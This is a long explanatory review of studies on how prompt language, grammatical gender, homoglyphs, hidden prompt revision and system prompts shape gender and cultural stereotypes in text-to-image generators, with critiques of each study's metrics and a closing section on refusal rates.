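The average change for feminine nouns is small, but some individual changes were large, in both directions. The share of women rose significantly in four of the 15 combinations and fell significantly in three. With Flux, it rose from 15% in English to 53% in French, but fell from 20% to about 10% in Italian. DALL-E 3 showed fewer women in all five languages than in English. Its share of women fell from 53% to 25% in German and from 50% to 26% in Russian, the opposite of what we would expect if feminine nouns simply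 led to more images of women.

The choice of nouns affects how to read the 51 points. The masculine nouns name stereotypically feminine concepts, so their English translations produced mostly women and the share of men had a long way to rise. Averaging the detailed results over models and languages gives these shares of men:

| Nouns | English | Chinese | Gendered languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine nouns for stereotypically feminine concepts | 23% | 32% | 74% |
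| Feminine nouns for stereotypically masculine concepts | 65% | 80% | 62% |

Chinese has no grammatical gender, yet Chinese prompts produced 9 and 15 points more men than English prompts for the same concepts. Some of the increase in men therefore occurs because the prompt is not in English. Saeed and colleagues suggest that developers have worked harder to reduce bias in English, though they say their data cannot prove it.

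A rough calculation can separate this general shift from the effect of grammar. If leaving English raises the share of men equally for both groups of nouns, and masculine and feminine grammar have equal and opposite effects, then the changes of +51 and −3 points in that share correspond to a general shift of 24 points and a grammatical effect of 27. With Chinese as the baseline, the figures are 12 and 30. These are only illustrations, because the two groups of nouns name different concepts. But they suggest that grammar has a substantial effect, about half as large as the headline figure, and that the general shift towards men hides the effect of feminine grammar by offsetting it.

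The templates also make it hard to attribute the effect to the noun alone, because GRAMVIS measures the effect of a whole sentence with gendered wording. The article, adjective and participle all change to match the noun. In French, for example, "un seul … engagé" becomes "une seule … engagée". One German template also changes "his task" to "her task", a clue that would influence an English prompt as well. Many of the feminine templates contain masculine words, such as the French "un humain" (a human), which may weaken the feminine signal.

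The word list includes nouns that don't name people, such as the Spanish words for perfume and ballet, and gives masculine articles to some feminine nouns, including the French "sage-femme" (midwife), which contains the word for "woman". Saeed and colleagues repeated the analysis within categories to check whether subject matter explained the effect. Among Spanish occupations, the masculine wording raised the share of men by 94 percentage points in Flux. However, only 15 of the 89 masculine nouns in the whole set are classed as occupations, so the result for Spanish is based on very few words.

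### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Friedrich and colleagues found no clear link between bias and grammatical gender, while Saeed and colleagues found a large effect. These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. TU Darmstadt's press release on MAGBIG reports that bias varies without a clear link to grammar, but it also quotes one of the researchers as saying that language structures have a considerable influence.

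MAD doesn't measure the direction of a bias, so grammar can change the pictures without changing the score. Suppose a model draws 70% men for "accountant" and 20% men for "nurse" in English. The deviations from 50% are 0.20 and 0.30, so MAD is 0.25. Now suppose the generic masculine adds 15 points to the share of men in both jobs, making it 85% and 35%. The deviations become 0.35 and 0.15, and MAD is still 0.25, even though the model now draws more men for both jobs. GRAMVIS would detect this shift because it records the change in the share of men.

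The feminine results also differ, with feminine wording working almost perfectly in MAGBIG and barely at all in GRAMVIS, because the nouns are of different kinds. The German "Doktorin" means a female doctor, whereas the French "sentinelle" (guard) is only grammatically feminine and can refer to a man, so a generator that draws a male guard has made no mistake. For GRAMVIS, Saeed and colleagues deliberately sought nouns without a counterpart in the other gender, which excludes the pairs that speakers use to tell men and women apart. Their results therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a German user chooses between "Doktor" and "Doktorin".

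Böckling and colleagues' comparison in FLUX.1 is closer to that situation because it uses ordinary occupations and reports the direction of the change. It supports the view that the generic masculine leads to more images of men, but one image per prompt is too few to show how many more.

### Evidence from 2026

The closest thing to a replication of MAGBIG in 2026 is *BAFIS*, which reused MAGBIG's English and German prompts on DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6.1, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Playground v2.5 and FLUX.1-dev. These models differed from MAGBIG's but were already old by 2026. As in MAGBIG, neutral prompts scored lower for bias than direct ones in both languages.

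Its finding that German reduces gender bias is less certain. The German prompts included feminine and gender-star forms that have no English counterpart, and the comparison by type of occupation appears to pool them with the rest. Mixing masculine and feminine forms would move the results towards an even split whatever the model's own bias. This could explain why the share of women rose from 14% to 30% in construction and maintenance but fell from 72% to 59% in healthcare and social services. With direct prompts alone, Playground v2.5 generated about 70% men in English and more than 80% in German, which suggests more bias in German.

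The study also used only four images per prompt. A fair coin tossed four times for each occupation would have a MAD of about 0.19. DALL-E 3, the least biased model in the study, scored 0.195. If that score was calculated prompt by prompt, it is barely distinguishable from chance.

Newer generators may respond differently. In Balestri's English test, GPT Image 1.5 drew mostly men and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew mostly women for the same neutral words. The general shift towards men outside English in GRAMVIS may not occur in a model that draws mostly women in English. Only a multilingual test of that model could show whether it does.

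A more recent parallel comes from language models. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.1, on 22 occupations and household tasks. When asked directly who usually does each job, the models answered much like people surveyed in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. When asked to write a script or other media content about someone doing the job, their output shifted towards men by an average of 0.72 points on a scale from −2 to +2.

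The shift was significant in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, but much smaller and not significant when English prompts described people from India, Kenya or Nigeria. Swahili and Yoruba, unlike Hindi, have no masculine or feminine nouns, so a bias towards men can appear in a local language without grammatical gender. The study measured text rather than pictures, but it is relevant to image generators that use a language model to expand the user's prompt, because that model may specify the person's gender before the image model begins.

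## Why do prompts in some languages produce national stereotypes?

A user who asks in Finnish for a photo of a German person may get a snowy forest, even though the request doesn't mention snow, trees or Finland. The language of the prompt has affected the image more than the meaning of the words.

The meaning of a prompt is what it asks for, such as a person from Germany. Its surface is its form, including the language, spelling and script. Translation changes the surface but keeps the meaning, so a generator that interpreted both versions correctly would draw roughly the same range of people for each. *SoS* (short for "surface over semantics"; Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher, 2026) tested how far seven open models depart from this.

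### Scoring meaning against prompt language

The study combined 171 cultural identities, such as German or Senegalese, with three nouns (person, woman, man) and three phrasings, such as "a photo of a German person", to make 1,539 English prompts. Native speakers of 13 other languages corrected machine translations of these prompts. Seven models each generated one image per prompt in each language, about 150,000 images in all. Four of the models (Stable Diffusion 2.1, XL and 3, and FLUX.1-dev) were built mainly for English. Kandinsky 2.1 and Kandinsky 3 also support Russian, and AltDiffusion covers most of the languages in the study.

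To compare the pictures, the researchers used a CLIP model to turn each one into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures have similar lists. They averaged the lists for all pictures of Germans, whatever the prompt language, and did the same for all pictures from Finnish prompts, whatever the nationality. The score of a single picture is:

SoS = (similarity to the average picture of the named culture) − (similarity to the average picture from the prompt language)

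Suppose a picture made from the Finnish prompt for a German person has a similarity of 0.61 to the average picture of Germans and 0.66 to the average picture from Finnish prompts. Its score is 0.61 − 0.66 = −0.05, which is negative because the prompt's language influenced the picture more than its meaning did. If the two similarities were reversed, the score would be +0.05, indicating that the meaning had more influence.

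Real averages are about this size. Stable Diffusion XL had the lowest, at −0.048, followed by Kandinsky 2.1 at −0.043, while Kandinsky 3 was almost neutral at −0.007. Only AltDiffusion had a positive average, 0.05, but it still leaned towards the prompt language in Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, three languages its developers had not deliberately trained it on.

Holtermann and colleagues report that every model except AltDiffusion had a "strong" surface tendency in at least two languages, and some in as many as six. But they call a tendency strong if its median score is in the lowest quarter of all 98 combinations of model and language, so about 25 combinations would qualify however small the effect. The result shows which models and languages are worst affected, but not how serious the problem is.

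A negative score means that a picture resembles others from the same prompt language, so it also doesn't prove that the picture is a national stereotype. A generator that drew butterflies for every Hindi prompt would score negatively too. Kandinsky 3 came close to doing that. Automatic descriptions of its pictures for Hindi, Japanese, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Amharic prompts often contained words such as "butterflies" and "dreamlike".

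### Agreement with human judgment

To check the SoS score, three annotators with German, Indian and Chinese backgrounds chose the best-fitting culture for each of 450 pictures. They had five options: the culture named in the prompt, one matching the prompt's language, and three picked at random. The researchers compared the majority choice with the SoS score and with an alternative method based on CLIPScore, which checks whether the picture better matches an English caption naming the prompt's culture or one naming the culture that matches its language.

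| Agreement with annotators | All languages | Without English |
|---|---|---|
| SoS score | 74.0% | 79.1% |
| CLIPScore | 78.2% | 76.3% |

The reversal comes from the English prompts, where the SoS score agreed with the annotators on only 51% of pictures, against 86% for CLIPScore. Holtermann and colleagues suggest that these pictures are so varied that their average is a poor reference. Without English, the SoS score leads by 2.8 percentage points, which is at most a dozen or so pictures and could be chance. CLIPScore still did better in Finnish, with 81% against 75%. The breakdown by language has no figure for Amharic.

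The score is more convincing for detecting language effects. Annotators agreed with it in 94.8% of the cases where it showed the prompt language having the stronger influence, compared with 86.8% for CLIPScore. An auditor could reasonably use it to find suspicious combinations of model and language, and then look at the pictures.

### Snow, saris and blood

The researchers couldn't tell from a negative score what a picture showed, so they had a vision-language model describe every image and looked for words that were unusually common in the descriptions for one prompt language. (The reliability of such descriptions is a separate problem.) Trees appeared in more than 68% of one Stable Diffusion model's pictures from Finnish prompts. More than a fifth of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures from Amharic prompts had descriptions with words such as "arid", "sandy" or "bush". More than 16% of AltDiffusion's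 pictures from Hindi prompts included a sari, even though the prompts named 171 different identities.

Not all of these patterns match familiar national stereotypes. Descriptions of about a quarter of Kandinsky 2.1's pictures from Chinese prompts mentioned blood, and the study also found scars and blood in pictures from Japanese, Korean and Arabic prompts. These look more like failures to process the prompt than cultural associations, but they are still a serious fault for a user who asked for an ordinary portrait.

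A fixed list of stereotypes would have missed the forests in the Finnish pictures. The researchers compared the common words with an existing dataset of visual stereotypes. FLUX.1-dev's pictures from Chinese prompts matched 61.9% of the terms listed for China. None of its Finnish pictures matched, because the dataset's only visual stereotype for Finns was "sauna".

The effect extends beyond portraits. When the researchers repeated the test in seven languages with houses instead of people, the scores correlated strongly with the original ones (r = 0.876).

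### How single letters change a picture

Earlier work had shown that the script of a prompt can affect the picture. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) replaced one letter of an English prompt with a look-alike from another script. Readers would hardly notice the change, but a computer stores the two letters as different characters. When the prompt was "A photo of an actress" and the "o" in "of" was a Korean, Arabic or Indian look-alike, DALL-E 2 generated women whose features, clothing and jewelry fitted stereotypes of the culture associated with the script. When the first letter of "A city in bright sunshine" was a Greek capital alpha, it generated Greek-looking cities, two of which resembled Athens.

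Struppek and colleagues traced the effect to the text encoder. They subtracted the encoder's output for Latin letters from its output for Korean ones, then added the difference to an English prompt after encoding. The pictures took on Korean features, although the prompt contained no Korean letters. They also retrained the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to treat five look-alike characters as the Latin letters they resemble, which removed almost all of the effect. Because they left the image model unchanged, the experiment is strong evidence that the encoder was responsible.

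The likely explanation is the training data. In a collection of mostly English captions, the few Korean ones tend to accompany pictures from Korea. An encoder needs only a few of these to link Korean letters with Korean scenes, but far more to learn what individual Korean words mean. A Korean prompt therefore triggers the association with Korean scenes more strongly than the meaning of its words. A version of CLIP trained on about a hundred languages showed no significant link between scripts and cultures, which fits this explanation.

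Ventura, Ben-David and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Cultural Chasms*, designed prompts that separate script, vocabulary and explicit nationality. They applied them to 200 concepts in ten languages and six models. These are the Russian versions for "food":

| Prompt | What it adds to the English version |
|---|---|
| a photo of food | Nothing (the baseline) |
| a photo of Russian food | A named nationality |
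| a photo of еда | One translated word |
| фото еда | A full translation |
| a photo of food йкуаскымдо | Meaningless letters in Russian script |

If the meaningless letters make the food look Russian, the script alone must be responsible. Ventura and colleagues also found that the more non-English text a prompt contained, the less reliably the models drew the requested concept. The wording may explain a little of this, because the word-for-word template leaves out the case ending a Russian speaker would use in "фото еды".

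### From script to text encoder

A language's script can't explain the whole effect, because Finnish uses the Latin alphabet and still had one of FLUX.1-dev's most negative scores, along with Korean, Japanese and Chinese. Across the seven models, scores for Chinese prompts correlated much more closely with scores for Korean (0.7) than for Japanese (0.3), although Japanese shares many characters with Chinese. How well a model handles a language seems to matter more than the script.

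Holtermann and colleagues examined the text encoders of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Kandinsky 3. An encoder processes a prompt in a series of layers, and the image model normally receives only the final result. The researchers instead generated images from the intermediate encoding at every fourth layer. Scores were only slightly negative in the early layers, except for Amharic in Stable Diffusion, and became more negative in later layers. In Kandinsky 3, scores for the European languages moved back towards neutral from layer 20, while those for most of the Asian languages became still more negative. This is what we would expect if the last layers encode the specific meaning of prompts in familiar languages but only general associations for prompts in unfamiliar ones.

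A score near zero in an early layer doesn't mean that the encoder has encoded the prompt's meaning, because pictures from early layers are often little more than noise. Each layer also has its own reference averages, so scores from different layers are not strictly on the same scale.

A multilingual encoder isn't enough by itself. Kandinsky 2.1 has one, but its average score was nearly as low as Stable Diffusion XL's, which lacks one. AltDiffusion also has a multilingual encoder, and its developers trained it on many more of the tested languages than Kandinsky's did. The difference suggests that the whole generator has to be trained on pictures captioned in a language before it can follow prompts in that language.

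### When the culture disappears

*Where Culture Fades* (November 2025; presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in June 2026) seems to find the opposite problem. When prompted in Portuguese or Turkish for "a traditional building", the models often drew one with no recognizable local features. The study describes these pictures as culturally neutral or biased towards English.

Its benchmark has 7,932 images from 15 language regions, each with two captions. One names the culture, as in "Russian-style silver enamel carved storage jar", and the other leaves it out. The researchers gave the captions to the generators in the local language and had two vision-language models assign each picture to one of the 15 cultures or mark it as unrecognizable. Random guessing among the 16 options would be right about 6% of the time. When the caption named no culture, the assigned culture matched the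 prompt language for 9.4% of pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, 14.8% from FLUX.1-dev and 25.1% from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the best of the existing models.

Naming the culture raised the figure from 23.1% to 44.4% for AltDiffusion and from 21.7% to 35.6% for another multilingual model, PEA-Diffusion. The researchers concluded that the models have the cultural knowledge but do not activate it unless the prompt names the culture.

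They then searched the text encoder for units that respond to words such as "Chinese-style", and found a small set in one layer. Switching these units off in PEA-Diffusion reduced recognition from 35.6% to 7.7%, close to guessing, even though the prompts still named the culture. Switching off the same number of random units reduced it only to 33.0%. Strengthening the units for prompts that named no culture raised recognition from 21.7% to 33.9%, almost as much as naming the culture did. The researchers also gave the models neutral English prompts such as "a tall building" and activated the units for different countries, which changed the building's style to match.

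These experiments show that the two models contain usable cultural knowledge. Failure to activate it may not be the only problem, because more than half of the pictures remained unrecognized even when the prompt named the culture. Strengthening the units also helped less on 100 captions from outside the benchmark, where it raised PEA-Diffusion's score from 15% to 22%.

The paired captions sometimes differ by more than the name of the culture. In the Italian pair, a bowl of pasta becomes a bowl of noodles, and in the Ukrainian pair, a bandura, a national instrument, becomes a zither. Part of the improvement may therefore come from asking for a more distinctive object.

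### Do the studies contradict each other?

Both studies tested Stable Diffusion XL, FLUX.1-dev and AltDiffusion, so a difference in models can't explain the contrast. The prompts and measures do differ:

| | *SoS* | *Where Culture Fades* |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | People of a named nationality | Mostly objects, buildings and clothes, with no culture named in the main test |
| Languages | 14, including Finnish, Hindi and Amharic | 15, without those three |
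| Measure | Does the picture resemble others from the same prompt language? | Can a judge recognize the culture of the prompt language? |
| Stable Diffusion XL | −0.048, the strongest influence of language | 9.4% recognized, the lowest figure |
| AltDiffusion | +0.05, the weakest influence of language | 23.1% recognized |

The results for AltDiffusion are consistent with each other because the language of the prompt has a limited effect on the model's pictures. The model usually depicts the nationality that the prompt names, and it usually adds no local features when the prompt names no nationality.

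Stable Diffusion XL looks more contradictory, since language influenced its pictures most in one study and was least recognizable in the other. But pictures can resemble one another without resembling a real culture, as Kandinsky 3's butterflies did. Stable Diffusion XL's pictures in *Where Culture Fades* also matched their prompts worse than any other tested model's, with a CLIPScore of 0.211 against 0.282 for AltDiffusion. Many of its unrecognized pictures probably failed to show the requested object at all, rather than showing a neutral version of it. The researchers tested their explanation about inactive knowledge only in AltDiffusion and PEA-Diffusion, and a model that doesn't understand the language may have a different problem.

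The two studies disagree about what a generator should do. *Where Culture Fades* treats a neutral jar from a Russian prompt as a failure, while Holtermann and colleagues treat it as a failure when the prompt language overrides the request. The first study says that cultural features should be appropriate and reflect real life, but its automatic score only measures whether the culture is recognizable, so a crude stereotype could score well. Neither study's score can determine when language should affect a picture, because that depends on the standard of comparison.

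A larger benchmark suggests that both kinds of problem are common. *On the Limitations of Cross-Lingual Consistency in Multilingual Text-to-image Generation* (August 2026) introduced LingT2I, a set of 33,000 prompts in ten widely used languages. It found that performance differed between languages and that patterns in the pictures reflected the cultural context of the prompt language. It also found trade-offs between the qualities it measured, so no single ranking of languages would describe a model fairly.

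### Newer systems

All seven models in *SoS* are now old, and newer systems may respond less to the language of the prompt. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models, including Nano Banana 2 and FLUX.2, on 960 everyday scenes, such as a teacher and students talking in a classroom. It scored the social values the pictures expressed, such as hierarchy or equality, from −1 to +1.

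Switching prompts from English to Chinese changed no value's score by more than 0.09 on average. Setting the scene in China instead of the United States had a much larger effect, raising the score for hierarchy by 0.31 with English prompts and by 0.28 with Chinese ones. In Nano Banana 2's pictures of one scene, a guest and host talked face to face when the prompt named the United States or no country. When it named China, the guest bowed and used both hands to offer a gift to an older man in a Zhongshan suit, a style of jacket associated with twentieth-century Chinese leaders.

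Language had only a small effect on values, but it could have a larger one on clothing, faces or scenery, which the study did not score. Lyu and colleagues also excluded the open models' Thai and Hindi results from those comparisons because the models performed too poorly in those languages. *PaMuk-Bench* (2026), a multilingual benchmark released in November, similarly found that open generators without extra training did worse in Hindi and Arabic than in Italian and French. Open models therefore still perform poorly in unfamiliar languages, even if the best commercial systems now handle many more of them.

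### What an audit misses if it only translates

If an auditor translates "a photo of a person" into Finnish and gets a snowy forest, the result doesn't show why. The model may have misinterpreted the prompt, applied a stereotype or tried to supply a local setting. *SoS* could detect the influence of language because most of its prompts named a nationality that didn't match the language. An auditor can do the same by requesting a German person in Finnish and a Finnish person in English. The language is responsible if snow appears only in the first case, and the named nationality is responsible if it appears only in the second.

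A model that draws identical pictures in every language may still be unfair. *Where Culture Fades* suggests that it may be giving everyone the same English-influenced default, which an audit of consistency would count as a success. Comparing the results of the translated prompt with those of a version that names the local culture shows whether the model could have drawn something else. Both versions must ask for the same object, or the comparison will have the same flaw as the one between pasta and noodles.

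LingT2I's unequal results mean that the auditor also has to check whether each model processed the prompt correctly before comparing who appears in the pictures. Otherwise a difference in how well the models process a language can be mistaken for a difference in bias, as happened with the gender scores for unfamiliar languages. The look-alike experiments are a reason to check the characters with a program as well, because a Latin "a" left in a Russian prompt by copying and pasting can change the encoding, and a reviewer can't see it.

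Results from Lyu and colleagues suggest that, in recent commercial systems, naming a country in the prompt has a larger effect than the prompt's language, so an audit that only translates its prompts could miss the larger effect even if the translations are perfect. Some of the systems they tested also revise prompts, so the text encoder may never receive the words that the auditor translated. Urman and colleagues found that the revised wording can add new stereotypes.

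## Does the bias come from the image model or from hidden changes to the prompt?

A snowy picture of Finland can have at least two causes. The image model may associate Finland or the Finnish language with snow, as several open models did, or a language model may have added snow to the prompt before the image model received it. The pictures can look identical, so auditors can't tell which model is responsible from the finished picture alone. Developers need to know, because retraining the image model would not remove snow that the language model adds to the prompt.

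According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, its documentation for DALL-E 3, prompt revision is meant to produce better and more diverse images and to reduce requests for forbidden content. Developers who connect their own software to a service can often retrieve the revised text, which ordinary users rarely see. Urman and colleagues collected thousands of these texts, including the following examples:

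| System | Original prompt, in English | Some of the details that revision added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | a lawyer in Finland | Snow-dusted buildings and a Finnish flag motif |
| DALL-E 3 | a person doing sports in Egypt | The Nile, with pyramids in the background |
| DALL-E 3 | an opposition politician in Australia | The Sydney Opera House and a koala |
| Imagen 4 | a person dressed for a party in Morocco | An embroidered kaftan, gold jewelry and lanterns |

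An image model that followed these instructions perfectly would still produce a stereotyped picture.

### How WORLDVIEW scores revised prompts

Urman and colleagues built a benchmark called WORLDVIEW to audit the revised prompts separately from the pictures. It starts with 280 short English descriptions of everyday subjects, such as "a living room", 20 in each of 14 areas including work, housing, religion and policing. Researchers from 12 national backgrounds wrote the descriptions together to avoid assuming a Western setting. Each description also has 31 versions that name a place and use a language spoken there, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. Native speakers checked the machine translations. Including the original descriptions, the benchmark has 8,960 prompts in 15 languages.

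The researchers submitted the prompts to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT Image 1.5 in April 2026. They calculated two scores from the revised texts.

The markedness score measures how far the revised prompt for a context is from the revised English default. As with the SoS score, the comparison uses lists of numbers, but here they represent texts instead of pictures:

Markedness = 1 − (similarity of the revised default and the revised prompt for the context)

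If the revised texts for "a living room" and "a living room in Italy" have a similarity of 0.65, the score is 0.35. Scores can be used to compare how much different contexts change the text. A high score isn't necessarily a fault, because a living room in Italy may well look different from one in an unspecified place.

The flattening score measures cultural flattening, in which a culture is reduced to a few markers that appear whatever the subject. The researchers listed the words that revision had added, excluding place names, and gave more weight to words that were common in one context and rare in the others. They then calculated prevalence, the share of a context's added vocabulary whose weight exceeds a fixed threshold, and spread, the share of prompts that gained at least one of the context's ten most distinctive words.

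Flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

If 18% of the words added for a country are distinctive and 92% of its prompts gained at least one of the top ten, its flattening score is (0.18 + 0.92) / 2 = 0.55.

### The American default and the Swiss chalet

The United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems, from 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom, from 0.24 to 0.35. Finnish prompts about Finland had the highest, reaching 0.47 in DALL-E 3, and Middle Eastern and North African contexts scored nearly as high. The ranking was moderately consistent across the three systems.

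Part of every score is unrelated to culture, because a language model can revise the same prompt differently each time and a country's name changes the text by itself. Revising the English default twice and comparing the results would show how much of the American score of 0.21 is ordinary variation.

Flattening was greatest for Swiss and Nordic contexts. Swedish prompts about Finland reached 0.55 in GPT Image 1.5, and prompts about Switzerland scored above 0.48 in every system, whether in German, French or Italian. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages. These results don't fit a simple contrast between Western and non-Western countries, since Switzerland and Finland are rich European countries. Some Arabic-speaking contexts had high markedness but only moderate flattening, which suggests their added details varied more with the subject of the prompt.

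The words for Switzerland included "alps", "chalet" and "fondue", those for Egypt "pyramid" and "sphinx", and those for Mexico "sombrero" and "mariachi". Imagen 4's top ten for French- and Italian-speaking Switzerland also included "lederhosen", which are better known as Bavarian and Austrian dress. The researchers themselves decided which words were stereotypical. A few entries are products of the software. For example, "Opus" ranks high for Australia, probably because a program that reduces words to their basic form changed "Opera" in "Sydney Opera House" to "Opus".

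The ranking also depends on how the researchers combined the two shares. They state that only high prevalence and high spread together indicate flattening, but the Swiss and Nordic contexts had high spread (77% to 96%) and low prevalence (15% to 22%). About a quarter of all words pass the threshold, so prevalence in these contexts was below average. An arithmetic mean lets high spread offset this. With the geometric mean, the square root of the two shares' product, the example above would fall from 0.55 to 0.41, below a context with 0.50 on both measures. The finding about Switzerland and Finland is therefore mainly that a few words appear across very different subjects, which is still a serious form of repetition.

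### Does the markedness score separate language from place?

An Italian prompt about Italy differs from the English default in both language and place, so its markedness score can't show which one changed the text. Most of WORLDVIEW's contexts have this problem. Germany's low score does show that a prompt in another language isn't always heavily marked.

Five countries appear in more than one language, which allows a partial check of whether the prompt's language affects the vocabulary. In DALL-E 3, nine of the ten most distinctive words for Finland were the same whether the prompt was in Finnish or Swedish. Nine of ten also matched for India in English and Hindi, and seven of ten for Morocco in Arabic and French. At least in this system, the named place seems to determine most of the distinctive vocabulary.

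GPT Image 1.5 returned 52.6% of its revised prompts in languages other than English. The researchers translated these back into English before scoring them, so differences in translation may have raised the markedness of some contexts.

*Lost in DALL-E 3 Translation*, a small early test by Jun, changed the language of the prompt without naming a place, which WORLDVIEW does not do. It asked DALL-E 3 for "an image of a man", "a woman" and "a person" in six languages, and generated 20 images for each prompt in each language. DALL-E 3 rewrote every prompt in English, but some of the revised texts still reflected the original language. Burmese prompts often became descriptions of Burmese people. More than half of the Zulu prompts produced a text that mentioned an African person, compared with about 20% of the English ones. None of the Korean prompts produced a text that mentioned Korean people.

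Revision also added gender to prompts that asked only for a person, turning 40% of them into requests for a woman or girl and 35% into requests for a man or boy. An auditor who saw only the pictures might have attributed that split to the image model.

### Testing whether revision causes the stereotypes

A stereotype can appear in both the revised prompt and the picture without the revision having caused it, since an image model may draw a London bus even when the prompt doesn't mention one. To test whether revision has an effect, Urman and colleagues used two open models that have no revision step, FLUX.2-dev and a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL. They gave each model the original prompts and the versions rewritten by GPT Image 1.5's language model. All other settings stayed the same, so a consistent difference between the two sets of pictures can be attributed to revision.

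A vision-language model described every picture, and the researchers counted the words in its descriptions. These are some of the significant changes:

| Country | Model | Word | Original prompts | Revised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | FLUX.2-dev | jack (as in "Union Jack") | 11.7% | 39.8% |
| UK | Stable Diffusion XL | jack | 1.8% | 17.9% |
| Australia | FLUX.2-dev | desert | 0% | 14.3% |
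| US | FLUX.2-dev | suburban | 1.8% | 12.9% |
| India | FLUX.2-dev | kurta (a long shirt) | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| India | Stable Diffusion XL | unpaved | 6.7% | 0% |

With prompt revision, the Union Jack became more than three times as common in FLUX.2-dev's pictures of Britain, although the image model and the original requests stayed the same. This is strong evidence that prompt revision can cause stereotyped images.

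India was a partial exception because the image models already added cultural markers. FLUX.2-dev produced bindis and dhotis from the original prompts, and revision added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. In Stable Diffusion XL, "unpaved" and "barefoot" were distinctive only with the original prompts, and "marigold", "rickshaw" and "cricket" only with the revised ones, so revision may have replaced an image of poverty with more festive clichés.

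The overall scores are less informative than the individual words. In FLUX.2-dev, revision moved pictures of all four countries further from the default, with the largest typical change for the United States (0.084) and the smallest for India (0.033). Extra detail of any kind can increase this distance, so an increase doesn't necessarily mean more stereotyping. By contrast, the flattening score rose by 52% for the UK but only 1% for the US. Some flattening figures in this test exceed 1, which is impossible for an average of two shares. They appear to be sums, which aren't comparable with the scores from the main audit.

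The experiment covered revisions from only one system and four English-speaking contexts: the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. The researchers themselves selected the revising model, GPT-5.4 nano, which is small. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Image generation*, lists many other models that can revise prompts, and a larger one might add different details.

In a further test on Switzerland, the researchers generated pictures from German, French and Italian prompts, from English prompts ending in "in Switzerland", and from GPT Image 1.5's revisions of the English prompts. The revisions again added words such as "fondue" and "lederhosen". Language and revision together had a slightly larger effect than revision alone, which suggests that both matter.

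The Swiss distances are hard to interpret, though. In Stable Diffusion XL, the median distance for revision was 0.78, but even unrevised prompts about the United States produced pictures 0.60 from the default. The researchers also didn't exclude pictures that failed to show what a German, French or Italian prompt had requested, which could make the language effect look larger. They revised only the English version, so the test doesn't show how revision would affect a prompt written in German.

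### How much comes from the image model?

In the main audit, an average of 33% to 46% of the most distinctive words in the picture descriptions, depending on the system, were also among the most distinctive words in the revised prompts. This overlap doesn't measure the share of stereotypes that revision caused, because the image model might have added some of the matching details anyway, and some of the other details may have been in the revised prompts without ranking among their most distinctive words.

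Comparing two activities gives clearer evidence that both the image model and the prompt changes contribute to the bias. In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) asked DALL-E 3 for one image of a couple cooking at home and one of a group playing soccer in a park for each of 208 countries. Alsudais labeled the clothing by hand and searched the revised prompts for the word "traditional", which neither original prompt contained.

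| Scene | Revised prompts containing "traditional" | Images with traditional clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking at home | 88.5% | 52.9% |
| Playing soccer | 4.3% | 27.4% |

The word "traditional" and traditional clothing were both more common in the cooking scene than in the soccer scene, as we would expect if revising the prompts influenced the pictures. But the word could also refer to the food, and people may be more likely to wear traditional clothing at home than on a soccer field. In the soccer scene, traditional clothing appeared in 57 images, including on spectators, but only nine revised prompts contained the word, so it cannot explain at least 48 of the images. Some revised prompts could have named a particular garment instead, but the image model's own associations probably explain many of these images.

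Hidden instructions can also affect a picture without producing a revised prompt that an auditor could read. In some newer open generators, a language model serves as the text encoder and receives the user's words along with a system prompt, which is a standing instruction from the developer. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) removed the system prompt from two such models and tested them on 1,024 prompts about people in various occupations. Their bias score combines gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, and runs from 0 for equal shares to 1.

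Removing the instruction lowered the average bias score from 0.902 to 0.890 in Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 in SANA1.5, though SANA1.5's gender score rose slightly. Park and colleagues conclude that system prompts strongly influence the encoded text, where they found fewer gendered associations without the instruction. But almost all of the bias in the pictures remained, so in these two models most of it must come from elsewhere.

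### Revision can also reduce bias

Prompt revision may be the easiest place to correct a bias, because a developer can change an instruction without retraining the image model. Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, had language models rewrite prompts for Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. The rewritten prompts produced more varied and less biased images, although the results of elaborate requests sometimes differed from what the user wanted. The method also had limits in some contexts, such as disability.

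The effect of a fairness instruction depends on its wording. When Park and colleagues used the same instruction for every occupation prompt, the bias score rose from 0.859 to 0.880 in Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 in SANA1.5. When the language model wrote a separate instruction for each prompt, after predicting which stereotypes might arise, the score fell to 0.804 in Qwen-Image and 0.746 in SANA1.5. Both scores were still much closer to the maximum than to the score for equal shares.

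Rewriting a prompt can reduce one kind of bias and leave another unchanged. For the default prompt "a family", DALL-E 3's language model described an East Asian mother, a white father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children having a picnic. That description would score well on a demographic audit for its variety, even though few real families look like this. The same system also added snow and pine trees to prompts about Finland, so instructions to vary people's ethnicity evidently don't stop a language model from repeating the same scenery.

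Revising prompts can make a generator usable in more languages. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion XL often drew landscapes when Jun asked for a person in languages other than English. DALL-E 3, which translated the prompts first, drew people for all six languages.

### Refused prompts

A commercial system may also refuse a request, leaving the auditor with neither an image nor a revised prompt. In WORLDVIEW, DALL-E 3's refusals were concentrated in politics. Its refusal rate was 72% for prompts about China, 66% for Taiwan, 52% for Ukrainian prompts about Ukraine and 50% for Russia, but below 17% in English-speaking contexts. The researchers retried each refused request up to five times, so occasional errors are unlikely to explain the gap.

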